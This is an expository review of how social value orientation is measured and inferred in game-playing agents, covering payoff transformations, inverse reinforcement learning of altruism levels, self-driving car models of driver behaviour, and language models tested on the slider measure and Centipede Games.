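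Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion formula keeps an agent's preferences the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount, since it depends on the agent's own payoff and the gap between the two agents' payoffs. The formula that Wei, Ogura and colleagues used for Cleanup keeps preferences the same under multiplication but not addition. With their settings, an agent prefers 2 points each to 0 for itself and 4 for the other. Adding 10 to every payoff reverses that preference, because the equal split is then worth 12 and the unequal one about 12.7.

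The weighted sum has limits too. If only the partner's payoffs double, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma drops from 33.7° to 18.4°. In a gridworld, adding a constant to the matrix can also change how often agents interact. Players score only when they interact, so with 10 points added to every cell, they might do better to rush from one interaction to the next than to gather resources.

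If choices are noisy, larger payoffs can also change behaviour without changing preferences. Under Charness and Rabin's probabilistic choice rule with a precision of 1, a 45° agent returns cooperation 67% of the time and a 0° agent 12% of the time. With payoffs ten times as large, these rates become 99.9% and practically zero. So if orientation is fixed, higher stakes should push the behaviour of prosocial and selfish agents further apart. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a suitable test for language models, which multiplies every payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by a constant. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that such scaling affects cooperation. That alone wouldn't show a change in orientation, since noisy choices would also produce an effect.

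### Changing the payoffs after training

Under the definition in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), an agent's policy does not include the rewards that shape it during training. If the agent has stopped learning and nothing it observes reveals the payoffs, changing the payoffs cannot change its behavior.

Suppose a selfish agent has learned the right replies for one of the three matrix games and then plays another game that looks the same. The table shows the result the interval test would give for the agent's angle.

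| Trained in | Replies to a cooperator, a defector | Tested in Prisoner's Dilemma | Tested in Chicken | Tested in Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | D, D | below 14.0° | below −21.8° | below −26.6° |
| Chicken | D, C | 14.0° to 33.7° | −21.8° to 63.4° | no angle fits |
| Stag Hunt | C, D | no angle fits | no angle fits | −26.6° to 90° |

The result includes the true value, 0°, only when the agent stays in the game it was trained for. In other games, the same agent looks spiteful, mildly prosocial or inconsistent because it is still applying behavior it learned for the training game's payoffs. Madhushani and colleagues could have run this experiment with their agents, but they don't report doing so.

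To respond to new payoffs, a policy needs information about them and training in which that information mattered. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents something close to this by varying the orientation instead of the game. At the start of every episode, a random draw sets the weights that determine how much of one another's reward the agents share. With two agents, the draw can produce any angle from 0° to 90°. Each agent sees a noisy version of the weights and the level of noise. Its orientation is therefore one of the policy's inputs, whereas McKee's and Madhushani's agents each kept one angle throughout training.

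After training, Baker set the sharing to zero, told the agents so, and had them play an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its payoffs are the ones agents A and B faced, halved and then lowered by 2, so the single-round threshold is still 26.6°. Agents trained without sharing always defected. Those trained with random, uncertain sharing cooperated with copies of themselves at 0°, as agent B did, and defected more against a partner that always defected.

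Baker's agents could use a stated orientation, but the experiment doesn't show that an orientation carries over to new payoffs. The given matrix stayed the same, and zero sharing was among the cases the agents could encounter in training. Their behaviour also depended on more than the angle, since Baker mentions that in most environments they did better when told they were uncertain about their relationships, even though there was no sharing or noise.

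### Language models that can read the payoffs

A language model's prompt usually states the payoffs, so the model can respond to a change in them without further training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral theories, and found that some of the learned strategies carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the models generalise. *Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to less similar tasks, and found that a model fine-tuned only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This effect depended on the training games, and repeated public goods games produced it.

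The most detailed results come from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 400 sets of payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other from those of a "moral" player that gives half its weight to what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy. This moral weight, κ, is not an SVO, because the player never values its partner's points.

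Lu and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of payoffs that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used with 112 people. The table shows how often the second player returned cooperation, next to the threshold that a fixed θ would imply.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 52.1° | 15% | 90% | 0% | 32% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 37.9° | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
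| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 24.4° | 31% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 18.4° | 29% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 13.0° | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 5.2° | 50% | 98% | 0% | 100% |

People returned cooperation more often as the threshold fell, with one small exception. GPT-4o nearly always returned it, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the model is largely insensitive to payoffs. The table doesn't establish this, because an agent with a fixed θ of 60° would also return cooperation in all six games. But GPT-4o hardly ever cooperated with a defector, and θ would have to be below 3.8° to explain that. No single angle fits both replies. A simple rule of copying the first player would fit them, and separate weights for being ahead and behind might too.

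As second player, the selfish version behaved exactly as intended on all six sets of payoffs. As first player, it always cooperated, even when its own stated beliefs about the other player implied that it would earn about 28 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from their choice of training examples, many of which made cooperation the best first move.

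The selfish version acted less like a selfish player in two games that were not part of the fine-tuning. In the Trust Game, a selfish player who receives an investment keeps all of it, but this model returned a share 55% of the time. It was more likely to return a share when keeping everything would have earned it 90 points than when it would have earned 80. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, which leaves both with almost nothing, so a selfish player accepts any offer better than that. When the selfish version was offered 15 points and would get 10 by rejecting, it rejected the offer every time, while the original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time and people 81%.

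This looks more like a well-learned answer to one game than a selfish orientation, because the model's choices as second player held up when the payoffs changed but not when the rules did. Even so, fine-tuning did shift the overall estimates that Lu and colleagues got by fitting a utility function, with terms for inequality aversion and κ, to choices from all three games. Aversion to being ahead, β, fell from 0.61 in the original model to 0.22 in the selfish version, where the training target was 0. Ignoring κ, those values correspond to angles of about 57° and 16° when the model is ahead. But κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17, away from its target of 0. In the moral version, κ was 0.41, reasonably close to its target of 0.5, but β was 0.44 instead of 0.

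Other researchers vary payoffs for reasons unrelated to social preferences. *GIFT* (2026) applies random transformations to payoff matrices during training so that the model doesn't adapt to one numerical scale. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on whole-number payoffs, tests them on other distributions, and scores how close their strategies come to equilibrium. On the largest games with normally distributed payoffs, choosing every action with equal probability passed the test every time. Good performance on new payoffs can therefore mean that the new games are easy, so a test of orientation also needs a comparison with random play.

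None of these experiments measures an agent's SVO before and after changing only the payoffs. The results from Lu and colleagues come closest, and they suggest that such a test should include games with different rules as well as different payoff values.

### When payoffs select the orientations

So far the designer has chosen the angle. In *Using a Social Orientation Model for the Evolution of Cooperative Societies*, Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues (2010) let the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma influence which angles survive. Each player in their simulation tracks both players' total points. Assuming its partner moves at random, it chooses the action it expects to bring the ratio of those totals closest to its angle.

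An angle means something different here than in the weighted sum. A 45° player wants equal totals, so it behaves like tit-for-tat, whereas a weighted sum at 45° would make it cooperate unconditionally in this game. Two players below 45° each want more than half the points and end up defecting forever. Two players at 45° or above are easily satisfied and settle into cooperation.

The simulation starts with ten random angles between 0° and 90°, each held by a tenth of the population. Players have offspring in proportion to their points, offspring inherit their parent's angle, and new angles occasionally appear by mutation. Even with constant payoffs, the population never settles. Selfish players exploit highly cooperative ones and replace them. Players near 45° then take over, because they cooperate with one another and resist exploitation. Angles drift upwards until there are enough easily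 exploited players for selfish ones to spread again.

Cheng and colleagues then varied one payoff at a time, with 20 runs of 100,000 generations for each matrix. Raising R, the reward for mutual cooperation, increased both the average angle and the average number of points, and cooperation was almost complete once R reached 4.7. Raising T, the temptation to defect, lowered both averages. Raising P, the payoff for mutual defection, increased average points about as much as raising R did, but when P came close to R, the average angle fell sharply and the population split into a very selfish group and a very cooperative one. This is probably because two selfish players then earn almost as much from each other as two cooperators do, so they have almost as many offspring.

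Average points are therefore a poor guide to the orientations in a population. The angles in this model also have a weakness, because they depend on a ratio of totals. A player at 23.2° has a target of 70% of the points. With the original payoffs and a partner that always cooperates, it reaches that share by defecting in 44% of rounds. If every payoff is 10 points higher, even constant defection gives it only 60%, so it never stops defecting. Changing R, T or P also changes how a player with a given angle behaves, so comparing angles across matrices is risky.

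These players inherit their angles and follow a fixed rule, so the simulation models selection, not learning. Selection can also happen in machine learning when developers train many agents and keep the highest scorers. If the agents differ in orientation, the payoffs of the games used for scoring will partly determine which orientations remain to be measured.

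## Can an orientation be inferred from behaviour alone?

An agent that learned to act by playing a game can't take the slider measure, because its policy can't read a line of allocations or mark a point on it. Engineers could encode the items as observations, but the policy never trained on anything like them, so its answers would mean little. *Agent Modeling in Stochastic Repeated Games* (Cheng, 2014) describes the same problem with programs hand-written for a particular game. An observer has to estimate the orientation of either kind of agent from its play.

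Agents with different orientations can behave the same way. Agents A and B both cooperated, one out of concern for its partner and the other for later gain. An agent may also cooperate because it wrongly predicts what its partner will do, or because its training ended before it learned that defecting yields a higher reward.

### When selfish learners cooperate

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that purely self-interested agents can learn to cooperate. Their agents use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Here, the situation is what both players did in the previous round. Each agent plays against a copy of itself that shares its estimates.

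Suppose the payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, and a reward in the next round is worth 0.6 times as much as the same reward now. The agents start by always defecting and get 1 point each per round, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If their initial estimate for cooperating in that situation is between 2.5 and 5.3, they eventually try cooperating. Because they are copies, they try it in the same round and get 4 points each.

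For a while the agents alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth only about 5.3. If their initial estimate for cooperating there was between 5.3 and 10, they switch again and cooperate in every round from then on.

The resulting policy, called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In this game, returning cooperation in a single round requires a θ above 14.0°, so applying the interval test to each round would produce the same kind of error as it did for agent B. Always defecting is also an equilibrium for these learners, so even an observer who knew their exact rewards couldn't deduce which policy they had learned.

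The result depends on optimistic initial estimates, little random exploration and enough patience. The weight on the next round has to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/3 here. In the game that agents A and B played, the same formula gives 1, so Pavlov can't be stable there however patient the agents are. Bertrand and colleagues saw similar cooperation when they replaced the table of estimates with neural networks. However, *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes cooperative equilibria as notoriously hard for self-interested learners to reach. An observer therefore has to rule out selfish cooperation, though it isn't necessarily the most likely explanation.

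### Working backwards from play to rewards

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and estimates the reward that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to estimate how much agents care about one another. They assume that agent i tries to maximise

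R_i = r_i + λ_i · (mean of the others' r)

where r_i is the agent's private reward and λ_i is its altruism level. This is the weighted sum that defines the SVO angle, written differently. Dividing own · cos θ + other · sin θ by cos θ gives own + tan θ · other, and for angles between −90° and 90° the division doesn't change which outcome the agent prefers. So λ = tan θ. An altruism level of 1 is an angle of 45°, and a level of −0.25 is an angle of −14.0°.

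In the matrix games, the observer knew the payoffs and had to find only the angle, but here the observer sees states and moves and has to find both λ and the private rewards. Each private reward depends on the state and the agent's own action, so altruism affects an agent's choices only through the states they lead to. For example, a chef who puts a tomato within a colleague's reach gives the colleague no immediate reward, but the colleague may earn one later by cooking it.

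Villin and Dimitrakakis link rewards to behaviour using the quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent evaluates its actions given that the others also choose this way. The choice rule is the one Charness and Rabin used, applied to long-run values instead of single payoffs. A parameter β sets the precision of the choices.

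This equilibrium isn't always unique for given rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as if it were. In the earlier Stag Hunt, two selfish players with a precision of 2 have three such equilibria, in which they hunt the stag about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. Multiple equilibria are a problem for methods that calculate an equilibrium from candidate rewards, but they don't affect the argument about what an observer can identify, because that argument starts from the players' behaviour.

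### Why one group is not enough

Suppose a chef shares a kitchen with one colleague, and the pot is either empty or full. When the pot is empty, the chef can pass the colleague a tomato or wait. A full pot is always empty at the next step. The table gives the chance that an empty pot will be full at the next step, with each of two possible colleagues.

| | Attentive colleague | Inattentive colleague |
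|---|---|---|
| **Chef passes a tomato** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Chef waits** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An observer sees the chef pass many tomatoes to the attentive colleague. The chef may want the pot to be full, or it may simply like passing tomatoes. Observing this pair can't settle the question, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. We can take any rewards that explain the chef's behaviour and subtract 1 point whenever the pot is full. If the next step counts for 0.9 as much as the present one, the expected loss is 0.81 points after passing a tomato and 0.09 after waiting. If we then add a private reward of 0.81 for passing and 0.09 for waiting, the additions cancel the losses exactly, so the chef behaves as before but has different motives.

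With the inattentive colleague, the expected loss is 0.09 whatever the chef does, but the added rewards still favour passing by 0.72, so the chef with the altered rewards would pass this colleague more tomatoes than the original chef would. An observer can therefore tell the two explanations apart by watching the chef with both colleagues.

Villin and Dimitrakakis express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix (the number of independent constraints it contains). The matrix has a row for each state and action, showing how the agent's action affects the next state in each of the two groups. With S states, the rank can't exceed 2S − 1, because adding the same constant to the value of every state can't be detected. In the kitchen the maximum is 3, and the two colleagues in the table reach it. If the second colleague behaved exactly like the first, the rank would be 2 and the second pairing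 would add no information.

When the condition holds, an observer who knows that an agent is selfish can recover its private rewards up to a constant. An altruist's choices also depend on its colleagues' private rewards, so the observer has to see the colleagues in different groups too. If there is one more agent than a group can hold, three groups may be enough for every agent to appear twice.

By the main theorem, the same observations also determine λ exactly. Changing an agent's λ changes its incentives in proportion to its partners' expected rewards, which differ between the two groups, so no single change to its private rewards can compensate in both. The proof assumes that the partners' expected rewards vary from state to state. If an agent's actions don't affect its partners, observing it cannot reveal how much it cares about them.

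### How well the estimates work

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a known β. For realistic data, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to every combination of private rewards and altruism levels and update it using the recorded play. The direct reward posterior (DRP) computes the equilibrium for a candidate combination and how probable the recorded moves would be under it. The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) first estimates the agents' policies, then looks for rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. One version, PORP-QIG, measures how much any agent could gain by switching to its best reply. The other, PORP-PSG, measures how far each policy is from a noisy best reply to the others, which is quicker to compute.

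The tests used random games with 512 states, five actions and three players. The players came from a pool of four agents, which allows four different groups. The altruism levels came from a uniform distribution between −5 and 5, and each method had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. In the table, 0 is a perfect estimate of altruism and 1 is the result of random guessing. MAMQL and MAAIRL are existing methods that work with a single group.

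| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP-PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP-QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | | 3.313 |

Spreading the same amount of data over four groups made the PORP-PSG estimate far more accurate. DRP did well even with one group, which the theory doesn't predict. Its prior assumptions about the rewards, including that they lie between 0 and 1, probably helped. DRP was less reliable in games with four players, and it took about 16 times as long to run as PORP-PSG.

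These errors are in λ, and their size in degrees depends on the agent's λ. If a random guess means a uniform draw from −5 to 5, a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. That is 32° for a selfish agent but only about 2° for an agent with a λ of 4. Four-fifths of the agents in these games should also have had angles beyond ±45°. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell strongly altruistic agents from strongly spiteful ones, but it provides much weaker evidence about the range between selfishness and equal concern, where most people score.

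The estimates were worst when play was either very random or almost perfect. Random play contains little information about motives. Perfect play only shows which action is best for an agent, which places the agent on one side of a threshold but doesn't show how far from the threshold it is. Mistakes help show this distance because an agent makes them more often when it values the wrong action almost as much as the best one.

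### An altruistic assistant that does not help

The second experiment used a 3,420-state kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs work there, two at a time. One gets a private reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All three are selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 1,000 recordings, either from one pair of chefs or from all three pairs. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred private rewards and an altruism level they chose.

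The table compares these partners with one that knew the true rewards. The last column shows the difference in the remaining chef's performance, averaged over the range of altruism levels. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded moves without estimating rewards.

| Method | Altruism error | Private reward error | Error in the chef's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP-PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
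| PORP-PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | | | 0.548 |

With PORP-PSG and three pairs, raising the AI partner's altruism level helped the remaining chef almost as much as it should have. With MAMQL it didn't help, and sometimes the chef did worse, because MAMQL hadn't separated private rewards from altruism. Suppose a chef blocks the pot to spite a colleague, and the method infers that the chef likes standing there. A highly altruistic partner will then help the chef stand in front of the pot, although the chef wants to deliver soup.

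This is good evidence that the private rewards were accurate. It is weaker evidence about the altruism levels, because the AI partner didn't use the estimated levels. If a random guess again means a draw from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to about 0.26 in λ. That is slightly more than the whole range of the chefs' true levels, so the method may not have been able to identify which chef was the most spiteful.

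### What the method assumes about the agents

The method varies an agent's partners, so it is especially vulnerable if the agent's altruism depends on the partner. A chef who passes tomatoes only to the more attentive of two colleagues may want a full pot, or may just like that colleague better. Reciprocity also makes altruism depend on the partner, as it did for Charness and Rabin's responders. If λ can differ for every partner, each new group of partners adds an unknown as well as data. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that depends on past behaviour to future work.

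They also assume that agents know one another's private rewards, but the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained had to guess each other's rewards from their own. Suppose such an agent has a λ of 1, and an apple is worth 1 point to it and 2 to its partner. The agent will help as though the partner's apples were worth 1 point each, so an observer who knows their true worth will infer a λ of 0.5, or an orientation of 26.6° instead of 45°.

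PORP doesn't require perfect play, but it treats rewards as more plausible when the agents' policies are close to optimal under them. This allows for occasional mistakes, but not for gaps in what an agent has learned. If the selfish agent that had met only defectors in the Stag Hunt later defected on a cooperator, PORP would tend to attribute the defection to a motive rather than to the agent's limited experience. The experiments recorded only simulated agents in equilibrium, so this kind of failure never arose. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures capture human irrationality.

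Under the equilibrium assumption, a reinforcement learning agent adapts its policy to each group. If its training has stopped and its policy can't adapt, a researcher can give it new partners and observe how it acts in new situations, but not how it would act after adjusting to those partners. To observe that, the researcher would have to train it further in each group or start with a policy that has learned to adapt to its partners.

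Where these assumptions hold, the method improves on judging rounds one at a time because it compares long-run values. It can therefore identify Pavlov as a sensible policy for a selfish agent, provided the state includes the previous moves and the observer knows how much the agent discounts the future.

### Changing the payoffs instead of the partners

Varied partners help because they change the consequences of an agent's actions while its motives stay the same. An experimenter who controls the payoffs can achieve this more directly. Suppose that an agent can give up c points so that its partner gets b points, and that it also has a habit of giving, worth k points to it, which the observer can't see. Under the probabilistic choice rule, if p is the chance that it gives,

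ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(k − c + λb)

The table shows how often an agent with β = 1, k = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 gives.

| Cost to the agent | Benefit to the partner | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 27% |

An observer who saw only the top row and didn't know about the habit would conclude that the agent values 2 points for its partner as much as 1 for itself, so that λ = 0.5 and θ = 26.6°. The observer can correct this estimate by comparing the other rows. Two more points for the partner raise the left-hand side of the formula by 0.5, or 0.25 per point, and one more point of cost lowers it by 1. The ratio of these per-point effects is 0.25, which is the true λ and corresponds to θ = 14.0°. The habit doesn't affect this ratio because it is the same in every row.

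The interval test also compares replies across payoffs, but it has no term for a habit. Estimating the habit and the weight together requires an agent that responds to the stated payoffs, as language models can. It also requires the habit to stay the same when the payoffs change, much as varying the partners requires λ to stay constant.

### Measuring programs in random games

In *Predicting Agents' Behavior by Measuring their Social Preferences* (2014), Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues tried to measure the orientations of software agents in games with changing payoffs. They studied 71 programs that university students in the United States and Israel had written for a tournament. In each round, two programs played a symmetric game with random payoffs. The programs weren't learned, although many built a model of their opponent as they played.

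Cheng explains how the researchers adapted the ring measure. One of its items offers 26 points for oneself and 97 for the other person (option A), or 38 and 92 (option B). If two players both make this choice and each collects what both choices give them, the result is an ordinary game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 26 + 97 = 123 | 26 + 92 = 118 |
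| **Player chooses B** | 38 + 97 = 135 | 38 + 92 = 130 |

Choosing B instead of A always gives the player 12 more points and the other player 5 fewer, so expectations about the other's move in that round don't matter. The researchers rescaled a selection of such games to the tournament's range of 0 to 9 points. They had a program play some random games against a test agent, followed by one of the ring games, and repeated this with fresh copies for each ring game. They then added up the points that the program's choices gave each side and calculated an angle from the totals. The measure gave the correct angles for simple agents with known orientations of −90°, 0° and 45°.

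However, the programs didn't know which round would be the last. A selfish program that cooperated to encourage future cooperation would still look prosocial, as agent B did.

Cheng and colleagues measured each program against 19 test agents with fixed angles from −90° to 90°. About 45 of the 71 programs had the same angle against every test agent. The other programs' angles varied, and on average the programs were more prosocial towards more prosocial test agents. So the assumption that λ doesn't depend on the partner was false for more than a third of the programs.

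The researchers predicted how two programs would do against each other by replacing each with a simple agent that had its measured angle and letting the simple agents play. With only the angles measured before any interaction, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.284, a typical error of about 0.5 points when the average payoff was about 5.5. Predictions improved with angles measured after up to 20 rounds with a test agent like the opponent. Because these are held-out predictions across many payoff structures, they are unusually relevant evidence that an inferred orientation can carry over. But they concern average payoffs, not individual choices, and the researchers report no comparison with predicting the average payoff every time.

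In related experiments, Cheng compared the angles of 28 programs with the ring scores of the students who wrote them. The correlation was about 0.4 at first, rose to about 0.55 and then fell as the programs responded more to their opponents. Among about 12 programs whose angles didn't change during play, it was about 0.6. Cheng also gave an adaptive agent the students' scores, so that it was more cautious at first with programs by less prosocial students. The agent avoided some early losses this way, but the advantage disappeared once it had seen enough of each opponent's play.

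### Estimating the orientation of drivers

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated SVO angles from the movements of human drivers, so that a self-driving car could predict whether another driver would let it in. They used inverse reinforcement learning on recordings from a US highway to learn what drivers value for themselves, such as progress and comfort. In their model, each driver maximises a weighted sum of their own reward and the other driver's. The model predicts a path for each candidate angle, and the best estimate is the angle whose path is closest to the one the driver took.

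The researchers tested the model on 92 merges, comparing the squared error of its predictions with that of a simpler model in which each driver treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the error by 5%. Using the best single angle for each driver throughout each merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. The best single angle is fitted to the whole interaction, so the 18% isn't a held-out result.

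The gain from updating could mean that drivers' concern for others changes within seconds. In one merge, a driver looks selfish at first, more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car is in. But the driver may have dropped back to avoid a collision, and any such reason that the learned rewards omit will affect the estimated angle. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the drivers around them. The same person is sometimes the merging driver and sometimes not, so part of that difference probably comes from being in a lane that is about to end.

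In a simulation with a true SVO angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars strongly affected each other. Before that it was very uncertain, and afterwards it drifted away from the true value. Schwarting and colleagues conclude that SVO can be estimated only when the interaction has real consequences for the drivers. The theorem about groups has the same limit when partners have nothing at stake.

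Later studies of driving have modified the approach. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) re-estimates a human driver's angle over a moving window of recent behaviour, and *SocialTraj* (2025) uses an estimated angle to help predict trajectories. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver personal reward weights as well as an SVO, so that impatience, for example, needn't be mistaken for indifference to others. A review, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes drivers' tendency to copy the cars around them, which is another possible cause of considerate driving. A driver who slows down because everyone else has may leave the same gap as one who wants to let somebody in.

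## Do language models answer the standard tests consistently?

Unlike a reinforcement learning policy, a language model can read the slider's allocations and choose one. It will nearly always answer, so the difficulty is knowing whether it would give the same answer if the question were presented differently. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) used the slider to test how well models follow a value assigned in the prompt. Saponara and colleagues gave the slider to eight models without assigning a value. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano; Meta's Llama-3.3-70B; Google's Gemma-4-31B; and the 9B and 27B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

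### From nine probabilities to an angle

A language model writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit) and gives every possible next token a probability. Saponara and colleagues number the nine options in an item and ask for a single digit, so the first token is the whole answer. They use only the five most probable tokens, so at least four of the nine options in every item get a probability of zero. They then rescale the nine probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of a complete set of six answers is the product of the six answers' probabilities. Each of the 9⁶ (531,441) possible sets has a slider score. Adding up the probabilities of all the sets with the same score, to the nearest degree, gives the model's SVO distribution.

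Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answer to one item doesn't depend on the answers to the others. This suits a prompt that shows one item at a time, but the resulting distribution doesn't show whether the six answers reflect a consistent preference. Suppose that in every item a model splits its probability equally between the own-maximiser's choice and the equaliser's, and that the own-maximiser breaks the tie in item 5 in the other player's favour. The two choices differ in three items, which makes eight equally likely sets of answers. One set matches the own-maximiser and scores 7.8°, and another matches the equaliser and scores 37.5°. The other six score between 14.6° and 29.4°, so three-quarters of the distribution lies in a range where a group made up equally of the two types would have no scores. The means are nearly the same (22.3° for the model and 22.7° for the group),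 but the spread of one model's distribution isn't comparable to the spread among people.

### Two prompts and two orders

Saponara and colleagues told the model either that it was a participant in an experiment and should make the choice it most preferred, or that it was an expert and should predict what a participant would choose. They tried each of these two prompts with the options in their standard order and in reverse.

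On average, the models scored higher when they predicted a participant's choice. Most changed little, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in the standard order. Its answers could still be consistent, because a selfish person who knows that most people are prosocial would give the same pair. The two most common scores in the researchers' human sample were 35° and 37°. Anyone who gives a model the slider therefore has to decide whether to ask for its own choice or for its prediction of someone else's. The first prompt leaves this unclear, because a model told to be "a participant" may be guessing what a typical participant would do.

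Reversing the order of the options is a cleaner test, since the question and the allocations stay the same. Scores fell on average, with Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scoring lower and GPT-5.4 scoring higher. A preference for early positions could explain the drop, since a model that always answers 1 scores 30.5° in the standard order and 14.7° in reverse. GPT-5.4's increase could come from a preference for late positions. Averaging the two orders removes much of this effect, but a model that always answers 1 would still score 22.6°, just inside the prosocial category.

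The differences between models matter more than the average drop. A 10° drop in every model's score would not change their ranking, but some scores fell and another rose, so the order of the options may determine which model looks more prosocial. All the mean scores lay between 8° and 37°, the range of the most common human scores, but this is little reassurance because random answers average 22.7°.

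### Default play in the Centipede Game

Saponara and colleagues also had the models play the two Centipede Games that people had played, one ending with nothing for either player and the other with an equal split. They asked the models for a decision at each of the six steps, given that both players had passed until then.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped almost every time at most steps. GPT-5.1 always passed in the game with the equal split, and in the other game it was likely to stop only in the second half. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third step onwards. Play varied far more between models than between endings, whereas the ending had a large effect on people.

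On average, a model's slider score had no detectable relation to how long it kept passing. This is only weak evidence that no relation exists, because with eight models a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and orientation and cooperation in people correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3. However, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also found that standard tests did not consistently predict models' play in three other dilemmas.

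Some of the models may not have understood the game. Saponara and colleagues gave them the comprehension test from the human experiment, and most had more than a 97% chance of answering all six questions correctly. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23% chance. The team kept these three in the analysis in case they still responded sensibly to information about a player's orientation.

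### Giving a model someone else's orientation

Saponara and colleagues tested that response with persona prompts made from the 56 different sets of slider answers in the human sample. Each prompt contained the options in every item, one person's six choices, the resulting angle and its category, and an instruction to act accordingly. The model played under every profile, and the researchers weighted the results by how many people had each profile. They measured the average difference between the model's and the humans' probability of stopping.

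This error fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the game with the equal split and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the game that ends with nothing. The average improvement per model was 36% in the first game and 25% in the second. The lowest errors were about 0.1, for GPT-5.4 Mini in the first game and Qwen3.5-27B in the second. GPT-5.4 Mini is one of the models that did badly on the comprehension test, so a close match to human play is poor evidence that a model understands the game.

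In the game that ends with nothing, six of the eight models were further from human play than a player who tosses a coin at every step, even with the profiles. In the game with the equal split, three of the eight were further away than the coin. Tossing a coin does well because people's choices are mixed. If 30% of people stop at some step, the coin is off by 0.2, a model that always passes there is off by 0.3, and a model that always stops there is off by 0.7.

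The same arithmetic may account for part of the improvement, because averaging over 56 profiles can turn near-certain choices into intermediate probabilities. Giving the models profiles unrelated to the game would be a useful control. *General Social Agents* (2025) includes such a control. It compares people's choices in Charness and Rabin's allocation games with those of models prompted to care about efficiency, self-interest and inequality, and with those of models prompted to like taxidermy, swimming and the television show *New Girl*.

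Saponara and colleagues instead checked whether higher scores in the prompt made a model less likely to stop. The table gives the probability of stopping at two scores, calculated from the curves they fitted to all eight models together.

| Step | Ends with nothing: 7.8° | Ends with nothing: 37.5° | Equal split: 7.8° | Equal split: 37.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 74% | 49% | 70% | 34% |
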